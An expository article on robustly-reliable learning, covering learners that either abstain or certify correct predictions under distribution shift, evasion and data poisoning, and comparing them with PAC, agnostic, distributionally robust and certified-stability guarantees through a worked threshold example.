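# Robustly-reliable learning: certifying that individual predictions are correct under distribution shift and attack

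## What it means for a learner never to be wrong

Robustly-reliable learning is a part of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from examples. It studies classifiers with a guarantee for each prediction. Given a new input, a robustly-reliable learner either abstains (declines to answer) or returns a label with a certificate that the label is correct. Rivest and Sloan studied learners of this kind for clean data in 1988. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) added an adversary who corrupts the training data. *Learning reliably under adversarial attacks, distribution shifts and strategic agents* describes later work that extended the guarantees to attacks on test inputs, shifts in the data and strategic manipulation.

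"Never wrong" means that a certified prediction is correct if the true labelling rule is of an assumed kind and the adversary has stayed within an assumed limit. If either assumption fails, a certified prediction can be wrong without any sign of it in the output. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) restates the guarantee for a learner that returns a label y and a number k: y is correct if the true rule belongs to the class under consideration and at most k training points are corrupt. A negative k counts as an abstention.

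### Inputs, labels and rules

An input is an item to classify, such as an email or a medical scan, and each input has a label, which here is either 0 (negative) or 1 (positive). The target, written h*, is the labelling rule that gives every input its correct label. The learner has a training sample S of m labelled inputs and a hypothesis class H, the set of candidate labelling rules, but it does not have h*.

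Some restriction like this is necessary. If every rule were possible, we could infer nothing about the next input's label from the labels of a hundred others, because whichever label it had, some rule would fit them all. The key assumption is realizability, which means that the target belongs to H. This strong assumption rules out errors in the training labels. It also rules out two patients with identical measurements of whom only one is ill, because a rule assigns each input a single label.

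For example, let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and let H contain the threshold rules h_t for every t in [0,1], where h_t labels x positive when x is at least t and negative otherwise. The sample has 100 examples. The largest negative example is 0.40, the smallest positive one is 0.46, and twelve positives lie between 0.46 and 0.60 inclusive.

The usual way to learn from such a sample is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns a rule in H with the fewest errors on S. Theorists often assume access to a procedure that does this, called an ERM oracle. In the example, t must be above 0.40 to get the negative at 0.40 right, and at most 0.46 to get the positive at 0.46 right. Every threshold in that range also gets the other 98 examples right, so ERM may return any of them, such as 0.43 or 0.46, and the sample gives no reason to prefer one to another.

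The set of all rules in H that make no error on the sample is the version space. Here it consists of the rules h_t with 0.40 < t ≤ 0.46. These rules agree about most inputs:

- An input of 0.40 or less lies below all the remaining thresholds, so every rule labels it negative.
- An input of 0.46 or more lies at or above all of them, so every rule labels it positive.
- For an input x strictly between 0.40 and 0.46, the rule with its threshold at x gives a positive label and the rule with its threshold at 0.46 gives a negative one.

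The agreement region of the version space is thus every point at or below 0.40 and every point at or above 0.46. The disagreement region is the open interval between them. Under realizability, the target is one of the consistent rules, so wherever those rules all give the same label, that label is the target's. The learner can therefore label the agreement region without error. It abstains in the disagreement region because the data don't determine the label there.

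### The two standard guarantees

Learning theory ordinarily promises something else, a low error rate. Suppose that the training inputs are independent draws from a distribution D, which the learner does not know. PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct") has two parameters, an accuracy ε and a confidence δ, both between 0 and 1. A class H is PAC learnable if some algorithm and some sample size m(ε, δ) exist such that, for every distribution D and every target in H, a sample of at least that size leads the algorithm to a rule h_S with

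$$\Pr_{S}\Big[\Pr_{x\sim D}[h_S(x)\neq h^*(x)]\le \varepsilon\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The inner probability is the error rate on new inputs from D. The outer one is there because the sample might be a freak.

For thresholds, the sample size can be calculated directly if no single input has positive probability under D. The calculation uses two intervals, one just below the true threshold and one just above it, each with probability ε. (If one side has total probability less than ε, a threshold on that side errs on less than ε of inputs anyway.) If the sample has an example in both intervals, every consistent threshold lies in one of them and so errs on at most ε of inputs. All m examples miss a given interval with probability (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so the chance that they all miss at least one of the two intervals is at most 2e^(−εm). This falls to δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε.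 With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.037, so in at least 95 per cent of samples, any consistent threshold errs on at most 3.7 per cent of new inputs.

That figure describes the procedure before the sample is drawn, and may not hold for the sample actually drawn. If D is uniform, the target is 0.401 and ERM has returned 0.46, then the error rate is 5.9 per cent and the sample is one of the unlucky ones. The bound also isn't specific to any input, so a user who submits 0.45 learns from it only that mistakes are rare.

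In general, the number of examples PAC learning needs depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a threshold rule can give a single input inside the range either label but can't make the smaller of two inputs positive and the larger negative. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. If the VC dimension d is finite, the number of examples needed grows roughly as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor in 1/ε. A class of infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable.

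Agnostic learning drops realizability. D now generates inputs and labels together, so identical inputs may carry different labels, and the error err(h) of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a random pair. With probability at least 1−δ over the sample, the learner must achieve

$$\mathrm{err}(h_S)\ \le\ \min_{h\in H}\mathrm{err}(h)+\varepsilon .$$

The promise is relative to the best rule in the class. If the best threshold errs on 10 per cent of cases, a learner that errs on 12 per cent has met it for ε = 0.02. It also requires more data, since the sample size grows with 1/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples the number of examples. A class still allows such learning exactly when its VC dimension is finite. But when no rule in the class is perfect, "correct according to the target" has to be redefined before anyone can certify that a prediction is correct.

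### A guarantee for every input

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, define the reliable learner through two functions that it computes from the sample: a prediction h_S(x) and a switch a_S(x), which is 1 when the learner certifies the prediction and 0 when it abstains. The learner is reliable with respect to H if, for every target h* in H, every sample S with labels from h*, and every input x,

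$$a_S(x)=1\ \Longrightarrow\ h_S(x)=h^*(x).$$

This definition has no ε, δ or distribution, so it makes no exception for unrepresentative samples. Suppose all 100 examples happened to be the same input, 0.90, with a positive label. Every threshold up to 0.90 is consistent with that sample. ERM might return t = 0, and if the true threshold is 0.43, it will then mislabel everything below 0.43. A reliable learner with the same sample certifies positive labels from 0.90 upwards and abstains on the rest. An unlucky sample can make it abstain more often, but its certificates are still correct. For the same reason, the training inputs need not be drawn independently from any distribution. Blum and Saless make this explicit for their own definitions, which require random sampling only for the bounds on how many inputs the learner can certify.

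The drawback is that the guarantee depends entirely on the assumptions, which data can refute but not confirm. If no threshold fits the sample, then realizability has failed or someone has tampered with the examples. But even if some threshold fits, the true rule may turn negative again above 0.95, where the sample perhaps had no examples, and the learner would still certify positive labels there.

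A learner that sets a_S(x) = 0 everywhere also satisfies the definition, because it never issues a certificate. Balcan and colleagues accept in both papers that this useless learner qualifies. Since reliability alone is not enough to rank learners, we rank them by coverage, which is the probability, under a named distribution, that a learner issues a certified prediction instead of abstaining. In the threshold example, coverage is 94 per cent if test inputs are uniform on [0,1], but at most 50 per cent if half of them fall strictly between 0.40 and 0.46.

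The pairing of error and coverage comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They measure a classifier's risk only on the inputs it accepts, so abstentions do not count as errors, and they study the trade-off between risk and coverage. Standard learning is one extreme, where the classifier must always answer and the question is how low the error can go. The other extreme is what they call perfect learning, where the error must be zero with certainty and the question is how much of the input space still gets an answer. Coverage depends on a distribution the learner does not know, so it has to be estimated or bounded by a theorem, which reintroduces probability.

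### How the world can depart from clean data

Everything above assumes that the training labels are correct and that the test inputs reach the learner unaltered. These assumptions can fail in three ways, each of which affects a certificate differently.

The mildest is distribution shift. Training inputs come from one distribution, P, and test inputs from another, Q, as when a hospital applies a classifier to patients unlike those in its records. Realizability now also requires that the same target labels both. Suppose that the true threshold is 0.41, that ERM has returned 0.46, and that all test inputs fall between 0.41 and 0.45. The ERM rule then mislabels every test input, however small its error rate under P. The reliable learner abstains on all of them. Its certificates remain valid because the definition covers every input, regardless of its source. Balcan and colleagues point out in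 the 2023 paper that this holds even when P and Q have no inputs in common. A shift can still reduce coverage, and in this example it reduces coverage to zero.

When an adversary can move individual test inputs, it is unclear which label should count as correct, a problem that distribution shift does not raise. In the 2023 paper, the adversary can see both the classifier and the input x, and replaces x with some z from a permitted set, typically all points within a given distance. Suppose the adversary moves an input from 0.39 to 0.47. The learner correctly certifies 0.47 as positive, but the original input was negative. If a loan applicant has nudged the figures on an application to get it approved, the label that matters to the bank is the one the honest application would have received. A certificate for that label has to include a reliability radius, which is the distance the input may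 have been moved without invalidating the certificate.

Altered training examples do the most damage, because the certificate assumes that the target is among the rules consistent with the data, and altered examples can make that assumption false. *Learning reliably under adversarial attacks, distribution shifts and strategic agents* gives the example of fake online reviews, which a malicious agent can use generative AI to produce in bulk with very little effort. In the threshold example, changing a single label is enough. Suppose the true threshold is 0.48 and an adversary flips the label of the example at 0.46 from negative to positive. If the next example is a positive at 0.48 or above, the sample still looks normal, and a learner that treats the labels as correct will wrongly certify 0.47 as positive.

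The defence is to assume a corruption budget, the largest fraction of training examples that the adversary may have altered, and to certify only predictions that would survive that much alteration. In their 2022 paper, Balcan and colleagues give the adversary a good deal of freedom within the budget. It may change inputs as well as labels, choose which examples to corrupt, and aim all its changes at one test input that it knows in advance. (Blum and Saless instead count the points that an adversary has added to a clean sample.) Certified inputs are then no longer equally secure. One false label was enough to spoil the prediction at 0.47, but a negative label at 0.60 would contradict all twelve positives from 0.46 to 0.60, so the adversary would have had to alter every one of them.

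Security researchers who follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), call attacks that manipulate test inputs "evasion" and attacks that corrupt training data "poisoning".

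## Choosing a guarantee: error rates, stability and correctness compared

In the earlier threshold sample, the largest negative example is 0.40 and the smallest positive one is 0.46. Suppose the target's threshold is 0.46 and ERM returns 0.43. The two rules disagree on inputs from 0.43 to just below 0.46. On uniform test inputs, the ERM rule errs 3 per cent of the time, which is within the PAC bound of 3.7 per cent for 100 examples. If all the test inputs come from that interval, it errs 100 per cent of the time. The reliable learner abstains between 0.40 and 0.46, which covers 6 per cent of the uniform inputs and all of the shifted ones, and it makes no errors in either case.

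Two other kinds of guarantee deal with shifts and attacks. Distributionally robust learning bounds the error rate on every test distribution within a set distance of the training distribution. Certified stability guarantees that a prediction would stay the same if an adversary altered the test input or the training data within a set limit.

| Guarantee | Promise | Assumption | Average or single input | Under an arbitrary test distribution | Trivial way to satisfy it |
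|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC learning | Error rate at most ε, with probability 1−δ over the sample | Realizability; training and test inputs are independent draws from one distribution | Average | Fails | Set ε to 1/2 and guess at random |
| Agnostic learning | Error rate within ε of the best rule in H, with probability 1−δ | Independent draws from one distribution | Average | Fails | Let H contain a single rule, however poor, and return it |
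| Distributionally robust learning | As in PAC or agnostic learning, but for the worst error rate over all distributions within radius ρ | Independent training draws; test distribution within ρ of the training one | Average | Holds only within the radius | In the agnostic version, make ρ so large that every rule has a worst-case error of 1 |
| Certified stability | The prediction does not change | Adversary within its limit | Single input | Holds | Give every input the same label |
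| Reliable prediction | The certified label is the target's | Realizability; adversary, if any, within its limit | Single input | Holds, though coverage may fall to zero | Abstain on every input |

Most of these guarantees can be met trivially, so a user needs a second figure alongside them: the error rate of the best rule in H for agnostic learning, accuracy for certified stability, and coverage for reliable prediction. The table leaves out some hybrids, such as learners that abstain on some inputs and allow a small error rate on the rest, and versions of reliability for classes in which no rule is perfect.

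### What an error rate costs in examples

For a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples that PAC learning needs in general is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

In 2016 Hanneke constructed a learner that reaches this figure, but ERM does not always reach it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the general bound for ERM has d·log(1/ε) in place of d, and that for some classes no learner restricted to rules from H can avoid the extra log(1/ε) factor, which is about 4.6 at ε = 0.01. The factor does not arise for thresholds, as the direct calculation of ln(2/δ)/ε showed.

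Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) prove in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that a much simpler learner performs as well as Hanneke's complicated one. The simpler learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, finds a rule consistent with each block, and takes a majority vote of the three rules. The vote is wrong on an input only if at least two of the rules are wrong there. Since the rules come from independent blocks, the proof reduces to showing that the error regions of two such rules rarely overlap by much.

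The constant in their theorem is 10⁷. For thresholds with δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about a billion examples to guarantee an error of 3.7 per cent, while the direct calculation requires 100. Such results show how the sample size must grow with d and 1/ε, but they are too loose for deciding how much data to collect.

Without realizability the sample size becomes (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and plain ERM does reach that. But this is the figure for the worst case, and Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, give a finer one that depends on L*, the error rate of the best rule in the class. From n examples their learner returns a classifier ĥ that, with probability at least 1−δ, satisfies

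$$\mathrm{err}(\hat h)\ \le\ L^*+C\left(r+\sqrt{r\,L^*}\right).$$

Here r = (d + log(1/δ))/n, and C is again very large (7·10⁸). No learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, whatever the value of L*. For ε = 0.02, ignoring constants, the worst-case formula gives 2,500 examples for each unit of d + log(1/δ). The finer bound gives about 250 if the best rule errs on 10 per cent of inputs, and 50 if it errs on none, which matches the PAC rate.

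Ben-David and colleagues study a case closer to reliable prediction, in which every input has one correct label but the rule that assigns the labels need not be in H. Whether the absence of noise reduces the number of examples needed depends on K, the largest number of inputs on which two rules in the class disagree. If K is finite, a learner that combines ERM with memorizing the training labels needs a number of examples that grows as K^(1/3)/ε, apart from the VC dimension and logarithmic factors, and for some classes no learner can do better. If K is infinite, learning still takes about 1/ε² examples, as in the general agnostic case. This applies to thresholds, because two thresholds disagree on a whole interval.

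*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) obtains the same agnostic sample size when the rules in H may be undefined on some inputs, such as those near a decision boundary. ERM can fail on such classes, so the paper uses a different learner. An undefined value counts as a mistake in this setting, unlike a reliable learner's abstention.

Each of these sample sizes has to suffice for every distribution. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, instead fix the distribution and ask how fast the excess error shrinks as the sample size n grows. They find four possibilities. Finite classes reach an exponential rate, e^(−n). Some infinite classes come arbitrarily close to that, others are only guaranteed a rate faster than n^(−1/2), and for the rest the error can shrink arbitrarily slowly. The constants depend on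 the unknown distribution, so a user can't calculate a figure for a particular problem from these rates.

### Error rates under a bounded shift

Distributionally robust learning still measures average error, but under the worst of many test distributions. For a training distribution P and a set U(P) of distributions near it, the robust risk of a classifier g is the largest value of err_Q(g) over all Q in U(P). Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, measure nearness with a family of divergences indexed by an order k greater than 1. For k = 2, the divergence of Q from P is the average under P of (r(x) − 1)²/2, where r(x) is the ratio of x's probability under Q to its probability under P. U(P) contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most ρ.

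The worst Q shifts as much probability as it can onto the classifier's mistakes. If the ordinary error rate is p, then for k = 2 the worst-case error works out to

$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

or 1 if that is smaller. With p = 0.03 and ρ = 0.1, the ERM rule in our example has a worst-case error of 10.6 per cent. The shift that moves all test inputs into the interval from 0.43 to 0.46 has a divergence of about 16.2, far beyond that radius, so the guarantee does not cover it.

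Since the worst-case error depends only on p and never falls as p rises, a rule with the fewest ordinary errors on the sample also has the smallest robust risk on it. ERM therefore needs no modification, but it does need more data. At ρ = 0.1, keeping the worst-case error to 10 per cent requires an ordinary error of about 2.7 per cent. Keeping it to 1 per cent requires about 0.05 per cent, roughly sixty times less. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that, for small ε, the sample size in the realizable case with k = 2 is of order

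$$\max\left\{\frac1\varepsilon,\ \frac{\rho}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right\}\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

For any fixed radius, the number of samples needed eventually grows as 1/ε² as ε shrinks, as in agnostic learning. In the agnostic case with k = 2, the exponent was already 2 and does not change, whereas the best earlier upper bound grew as 1/ε⁴.

Under these divergences, if P gives some set of inputs probability zero, so does every Q in U(P). A hospital whose records include no children therefore gets no guarantee about children, however large the radius. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) avoids this limitation by using Wasserstein distance, the average distance inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The method adds random noise to each test input before classifying it, and the paper shows that the resulting model's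 accuracy changes by at most a known function of the distance. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, a shift that moves inputs by 0.1 on average can lower accuracy by at most 16 percentage points.

But Kumar and colleagues allow only moves that preserve an input's label, and set the distance to infinity otherwise. With the target at 0.46, 54 per cent of uniform inputs are positive, while every input from 0.43 up to 0.46 is negative. Some labels would have to change, so the shift in our example is also outside every finite radius under this measure. A smaller shift could fall within a finite radius, but the user would still have only a bound on the share of wrong answers and wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

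### A stable prediction can be wrong

A stability certificate applies to a single input, but it does not show that the prediction matches the target. Balcan and colleagues note that a constant function always qualifies as certified robust, since nothing an adversary does to the input can change its output. Similarly, a learner that ignores its training data and labels everything negative is stable against any amount of poisoning, but with the target at 0.46 it is wrong on 54 per cent of uniformly distributed inputs.

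Practical methods start from better classifiers than that, but the gap remains. Randomized smoothing, the best-known method for test inputs, adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. A small move of the input changes the distribution of the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the usual form of the certificate. The label stays the same for any move shorter than

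$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0)-\Phi^{-1}(p_1)\right),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₀ is a lower confidence bound on the winning label's share of the copies, p₁ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

For the ERM rule with its threshold at 0.43, the input 0.45 and σ = 0.05, about 65.5 per cent of the noisy copies land above 0.43 and get a positive label. With enough copies to make the confidence bounds tight, r comes to 0.02. The certificate is valid, because any move shorter than 0.02 leaves the input above 0.43. But the prediction is wrong, because the target labels 0.45 negative.

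Researchers measure correctness and stability together with certified accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs on which the prediction is both right and certifiably stable at a given radius. Like an error rate, it is an average over the distribution of the test set. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tabulates results for earlier methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes. The best reached 69.8 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2 per cent at a radius of 3.0, where the radius limits the sum of the changes to all pixel values. Classifiers not trained on noisy images scored between 7 and 13 per cent, while one that always predicts the same class would score 10 per cent at every radius.

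Smoothing is also slow. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of that sampling with an analytic approximation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, and applies this to models with a billion parameters. Its certificates require no random sampling, but they still guarantee only stability.

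*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing beyond images, to a language model that detects attacks in network traffic. Its certified accuracy counts both wrong answers and abstentions as failures. The detector's accuracy under simulated attacks was up to 30 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because the simulated attacks covered only inputs that the detector had classified correctly beforehand.

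For poisoned training data, the standard method is to partition and vote, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2021. The learner divides the training examples into separate portions, trains a classifier on each and returns the majority label. Since each example belongs to one portion, an adversary who alters one example can change at most one vote, and each changed vote narrows the margin by two. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives this count, with ties going to the lower-index label. If 38 of 50 classifiers vote positive (label 1) and 12 vote negative (label 0), altering any 12 examples cannot change the prediction. Altering 13 could produce a 25–25 tie, which would make the prediction negative.

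The running example shows that a prediction can be certified as stable and still be wrong. The 100 examples are divided into ten portions, and each classifier puts its threshold just above the largest negative example in its portion. No negative example exceeds 0.40, so all ten classifiers label 0.45 positive. The method certifies that altering up to four examples cannot change this unanimous prediction, but the prediction is wrong even when no examples are altered.

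Recent work has tightened these certificates and extended them to other data. The count above assumes that one altered example can always flip a classifier. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* examines the individual classifiers to identify those that would take more than one false label to flip, which gives larger certified budgets. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts the method to networks of linked items, where examples are not independent. It assigns each link to a portion by the features of the two items it joins, so altering one link can't move another to a different portion. This works only if the attacker can't change those features.

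### Where probability enters

A PAC learning guarantee can fail if the training sample is unlucky, and δ limits the probability of this. Randomized smoothing relies on random noise, so a certificate can itself be false by chance. *LipNeXt* puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1 per cent but describes even that as too high where security is critical.

Correctness certificates can also have a failure probability. In their 2022 paper, Balcan and colleagues call a learner (1−γ)-probably robustly-reliable if, with probability at least 1−γ over the draw of the clean sample, all of its certificates at the required level are correct. If this holds with γ = 0 for every distribution of inputs, they call the learner strongly robustly-reliable. The threshold learner meets this stronger definition because, under its assumptions, it issues no false certificate for any sample.

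Its coverage, by contrast, depends on which training sample is drawn. With 100 uniform training inputs and a target away from the ends of the range, the gap between the nearest negative and nearest positive examples averages about 0.02, so the learner answers about 98 per cent of uniform test inputs. In 95 per cent of samples it answers at least 95.3 per cent. A gap of 0.06 or more, like the one in our example, occurs in about 1.5 per cent of samples. The user in that example can see from the training sample that the extra abstentions will fall between 0.40 and 0.46.

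## Certifying a prediction when all consistent rules agree

With thresholds, the largest negative example and the smallest positive example determine the version space. Most classes have version spaces that are harder to describe, such as the infinite set of lines that separate two groups of points in the plane. But to certify a prediction, the learner only needs to check whether the consistent rules disagree about that one input.

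### The two-label test

Given a sample S and a test input x, the learner looks for two things:

- a rule in H that fits all of S and labels x negative;
- a rule in H that fits all of S and labels x positive.

If only one of these exists, the learner certifies the corresponding label. If both exist, it abstains. If neither exists, no rule in H fits S, because any rule that did would give x one of the two labels. One of the assumptions is then false.

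In the threshold example, a rule that labels 0.47 negative would mislabel the positive example at 0.46, so the learner certifies a positive label. At 0.45, the learner finds a consistent rule for each label, so it abstains.

An ERM oracle can carry out both searches. The learner adds x to the sample with a negative label, runs the oracle and checks whether the resulting rule makes any errors, then does the same with a positive label. El-Yaniv and Wiener apply this in their 2010 paper to linear classifiers, which label a point by the side of a line, plane or hyperplane it falls on. Each search then checks whether a hyperplane can separate two finite sets of points, which fast algorithms can do. The learner has to repeat both searches for every test input, which takes a lot of computation for some classes of rules.

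A learner that only has to avoid false positives can skip the test's run with the positive label, which gives the closure algorithm. If the training data may be corrupt, the learner has to compare error counts instead of looking for a perfect fit.

### Why no reliable learner can answer more often

The certificates are correct because, under realizability, the target is one of the consistent rules. The search for a consistent rule that gives x the target's label therefore always succeeds, so if the search succeeds for only one label, that label is the target's.

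The learner also certifies as many inputs as any reliable learner can. Suppose two rules in H, h₀ and h₁, both fit S, but h₀ labels x negative and h₁ labels it positive. Either could be the target, and the sample would be the same in both cases, so a learner must treat x the same way in both. Whichever label it gives would be wrong for one of the two targets, so a learner that is never wrong must abstain on x.

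This argument applies to every input in the disagreement region, so a reliable learner can certify only inputs in the agreement region. The two-label test certifies all of those inputs, so its coverage is the highest possible under every distribution of test inputs, including a shifted one.

El-Yaniv and Wiener require only an error rate of zero, which a learner could achieve while still being wrong on inputs that never occur. Their proof therefore needs one more step. They construct a distribution that gives the disputed input x a small probability ε and divides the remaining 1−ε equally among the m sample points. There is some chance that m draws from this distribution reproduce S exactly. If they do, a learner that answers on x has an error rate of at least ε for one of the two possible targets.

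El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the common practice of abstaining when a classifier's confidence score is low does not give this optimal learner. Suppose ERM returns the threshold 0.43, and the classifier abstains on inputs within 0.05 of it. It then abstains at 0.47, even though all consistent thresholds give that input the same label. With a distance of 0.02, it answers at 0.455, where consistent thresholds disagree. El-Yaniv and Wiener suggest abstaining only if confidence is low and the input is in the disagreement region. The extra answers are all correct under realizability. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that this rule improved the usual distance-based method for linear classifiers.

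The optimality result covers only learners that never err. For users who can accept some errors, El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a learner that always answers in the agreement region and answers in the disagreement region with a fixed probability α. Setting α to 0 gives the reliable learner and setting it to 1 gives ordinary ERM.

### From "I don't know" to perfect selective classification

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, set out the two requirements that later work adopted. Their learner outputs a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". The learner is reliable if the program's "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. It is useful if, with probability at least 1−δ, the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs. In PAC learning, ε limits mistakes instead.

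They were mainly concerned with computation. They wanted to learn any rule that a Boolean circuit of moderate size can compute, but learning such rules from labelled examples alone is probably infeasible. So in their scheme, a teacher breaks the rule into simple steps and teaches them one at a time. Their example is a simplified version of the US tax rule for who counts as a dependent. The student first learns conditions such as "is my child or my parent" and "is under 19 or in college", and then learns how they combine.

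Each step is an AND or an OR of two earlier quantities, so it has a limited number K of candidate formulas. The learner keeps every candidate that fits the examples instead of choosing one. The teacher's labels give the value of the current step but not of the earlier ones, so the learner uses an example only if the surviving candidates for each earlier step all agree on that step's value. That value must be right, since the true formula is among the candidates. The finished program applies the same check to new inputs and outputs "I don't know" if the check fails. It can also identify the step that caused the disagreement, so the learner can ask for more teaching on that step.

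With l steps, Rivest and Sloan set the accuracy for each step at ε/(lK). There are at most lK candidates overall. If every surviving candidate errs on at most that fraction of inputs, then the inputs on which any of them errs make up at most ε. For a single step, the same reasoning shows that the number of examples needed to certify all but a fraction ε of inputs is at most

$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln K+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

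This is K times the standard PAC figure for a class of K rules. The figure is higher for reliable learning because a single bad rule can make the learner abstain on an input, and different bad rules can cause abstentions on different inputs.

El-Yaniv and Wiener arrived at the agreement-region learner in 2010 without citing Rivest and Sloan, and believed that nobody had studied perfect learning before. They proved a better bound for finite classes. With probability at least 1−δ,

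$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{m}\left(|H|\ln 2+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

The proof applies a union bound to sets of rules instead of single rules. Take any set G of rules whose agreement region has probability at most 1−ε. The rules in G can all be consistent with the training data only if they agree on every training example, which happens with probability at most (1−ε)^m. There are at most 2^|H| such sets, so the probability that the version space is one of them is at most 2^|H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

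For 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this coverage bound guarantees that the learner abstains on at most 7.0 per cent of inputs. The argument based on single rules gives a limit of 99 per cent. For the same class and sample, the PAC bound limits the error rate to 0.1 per cent. The PAC bound is much smaller because it depends on ln|H|, while the coverage bound depends on |H|.

That dependence is unavoidable for some classes. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider a class in which each rule labels exactly one of n rare inputs positive and everything else negative. A negative example at one rare input eliminates only the rule that labels that input positive. Until the learner sees a positive example, it must abstain on every rare input it has not seen, because any of them could be the positive one. For n = 1,000 and m = 10,000, there is a distribution under which the learner abstains on at least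 1.2 per cent of inputs in at least 5 per cent of samples. The upper and lower bounds differ by a constant factor of about six.

### Easy to learn, almost impossible to certify

With infinitely many rules of this kind, coverage can fall to zero. Let the inputs be uniform on [0,1], and let H contain a rule for every interval [a,b], however short, that labels the interval positive and everything else negative. This class is easy by the standards of PAC learning because its VC dimension is 2. An interval can give two points any combination of labels, but it can't make the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative.

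Suppose the target is the interval from 0.500 to 0.501. About 90 per cent of samples of 100 examples contain no positive examples. In such a sample, every consistent interval fits into a gap between two examples or between an example and an end of the range. The widest gap is about 0.05 on average, so even the worst consistent rule typically errs on about 5 per cent of inputs. A rule with a very short interval errs on little more than 0.1 per cent.

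The reliable learner can certify only the 100 sample points, which together have probability zero. For any other point x, an interval around x that is shorter than the distance to the nearest example contains no examples. The corresponding rule fits the sample and labels x positive. A rule with a short interval around some other unseen point also fits the sample, but labels x negative. Because these rules disagree, the learner must abstain on x.

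More data would help in this example because a positive example would eventually appear. If the target interval is the single point 0.5, a positive example will almost certainly never appear, so coverage stays at zero for any sample size, even though the error rate of every consistent rule shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If the target is the interval from 0.3 to 0.6, a sample of 100 will almost always contain positives. The learner is then unsure only about the gap between positive and negative examples at each end of the interval, and its average coverage is about 96 per cent.

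A stronger assumption would also restore coverage. Suppose H contains only intervals at least 0.1 long and the rule that labels everything negative. If all 100 examples are negative and every gap is narrower than 0.1, no interval in H fits them, so the learner certifies every input as negative. But if the true interval runs from 0.500 to 0.501, the true rule is not in H, so realizability fails and the certificates inside that interval are wrong.

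El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that linear classifiers can fail in the same way. They place the inputs on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, with the target line between them. The tangent at any point on one arc has the rest of that arc on one side and the whole of the other arc on the other. If the tangent is shifted slightly towards its own arc, it cuts off a small piece of the arc around that point. When the point is unseen, the piece can be small enough to contain no training examples, so the shifted line fits the whole sample but mislabels the point. The learner must therefore abstain on every unseen point, and coverage is zero for every sample size, even though lines in the plane have VC dimension 3.

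A finite VC dimension therefore doesn't guarantee any coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener give two kinds of weaker guarantee. One uses the version space compression set, the smallest part of the sample that would produce the same version space. For thresholds it consists of two examples, here 0.40 and 0.46. If this set is small compared with the sample, the agreement region has a simple shape, and the learner can bound its coverage without knowing the distribution. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, their formula guarantees coverage of about 67 per cent in the threshold example, where the actual coverage under uniform inputs is 94 per cent. For intervals with only negative examples, the compression set is the entire sample, so the formula guarantees no coverage.

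The other guarantee assumes a type of distribution. If the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians in d dimensions, linear classifiers have coverage of at least

$$1-O\!\left(\frac{(\log m)^{d^2}}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\delta^{(d+3)/2}}\right).$$

This bound shows that coverage approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows, and El-Yaniv and Wiener regard it as a strong sign that perfect learning could be useful in practice. But it is far too loose to plan with. Even in two dimensions, with δ = 0.05 and the hidden constant set to 1, it doesn't guarantee any coverage until the sample exceeds about 250 million examples.

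### The disagreement coefficient

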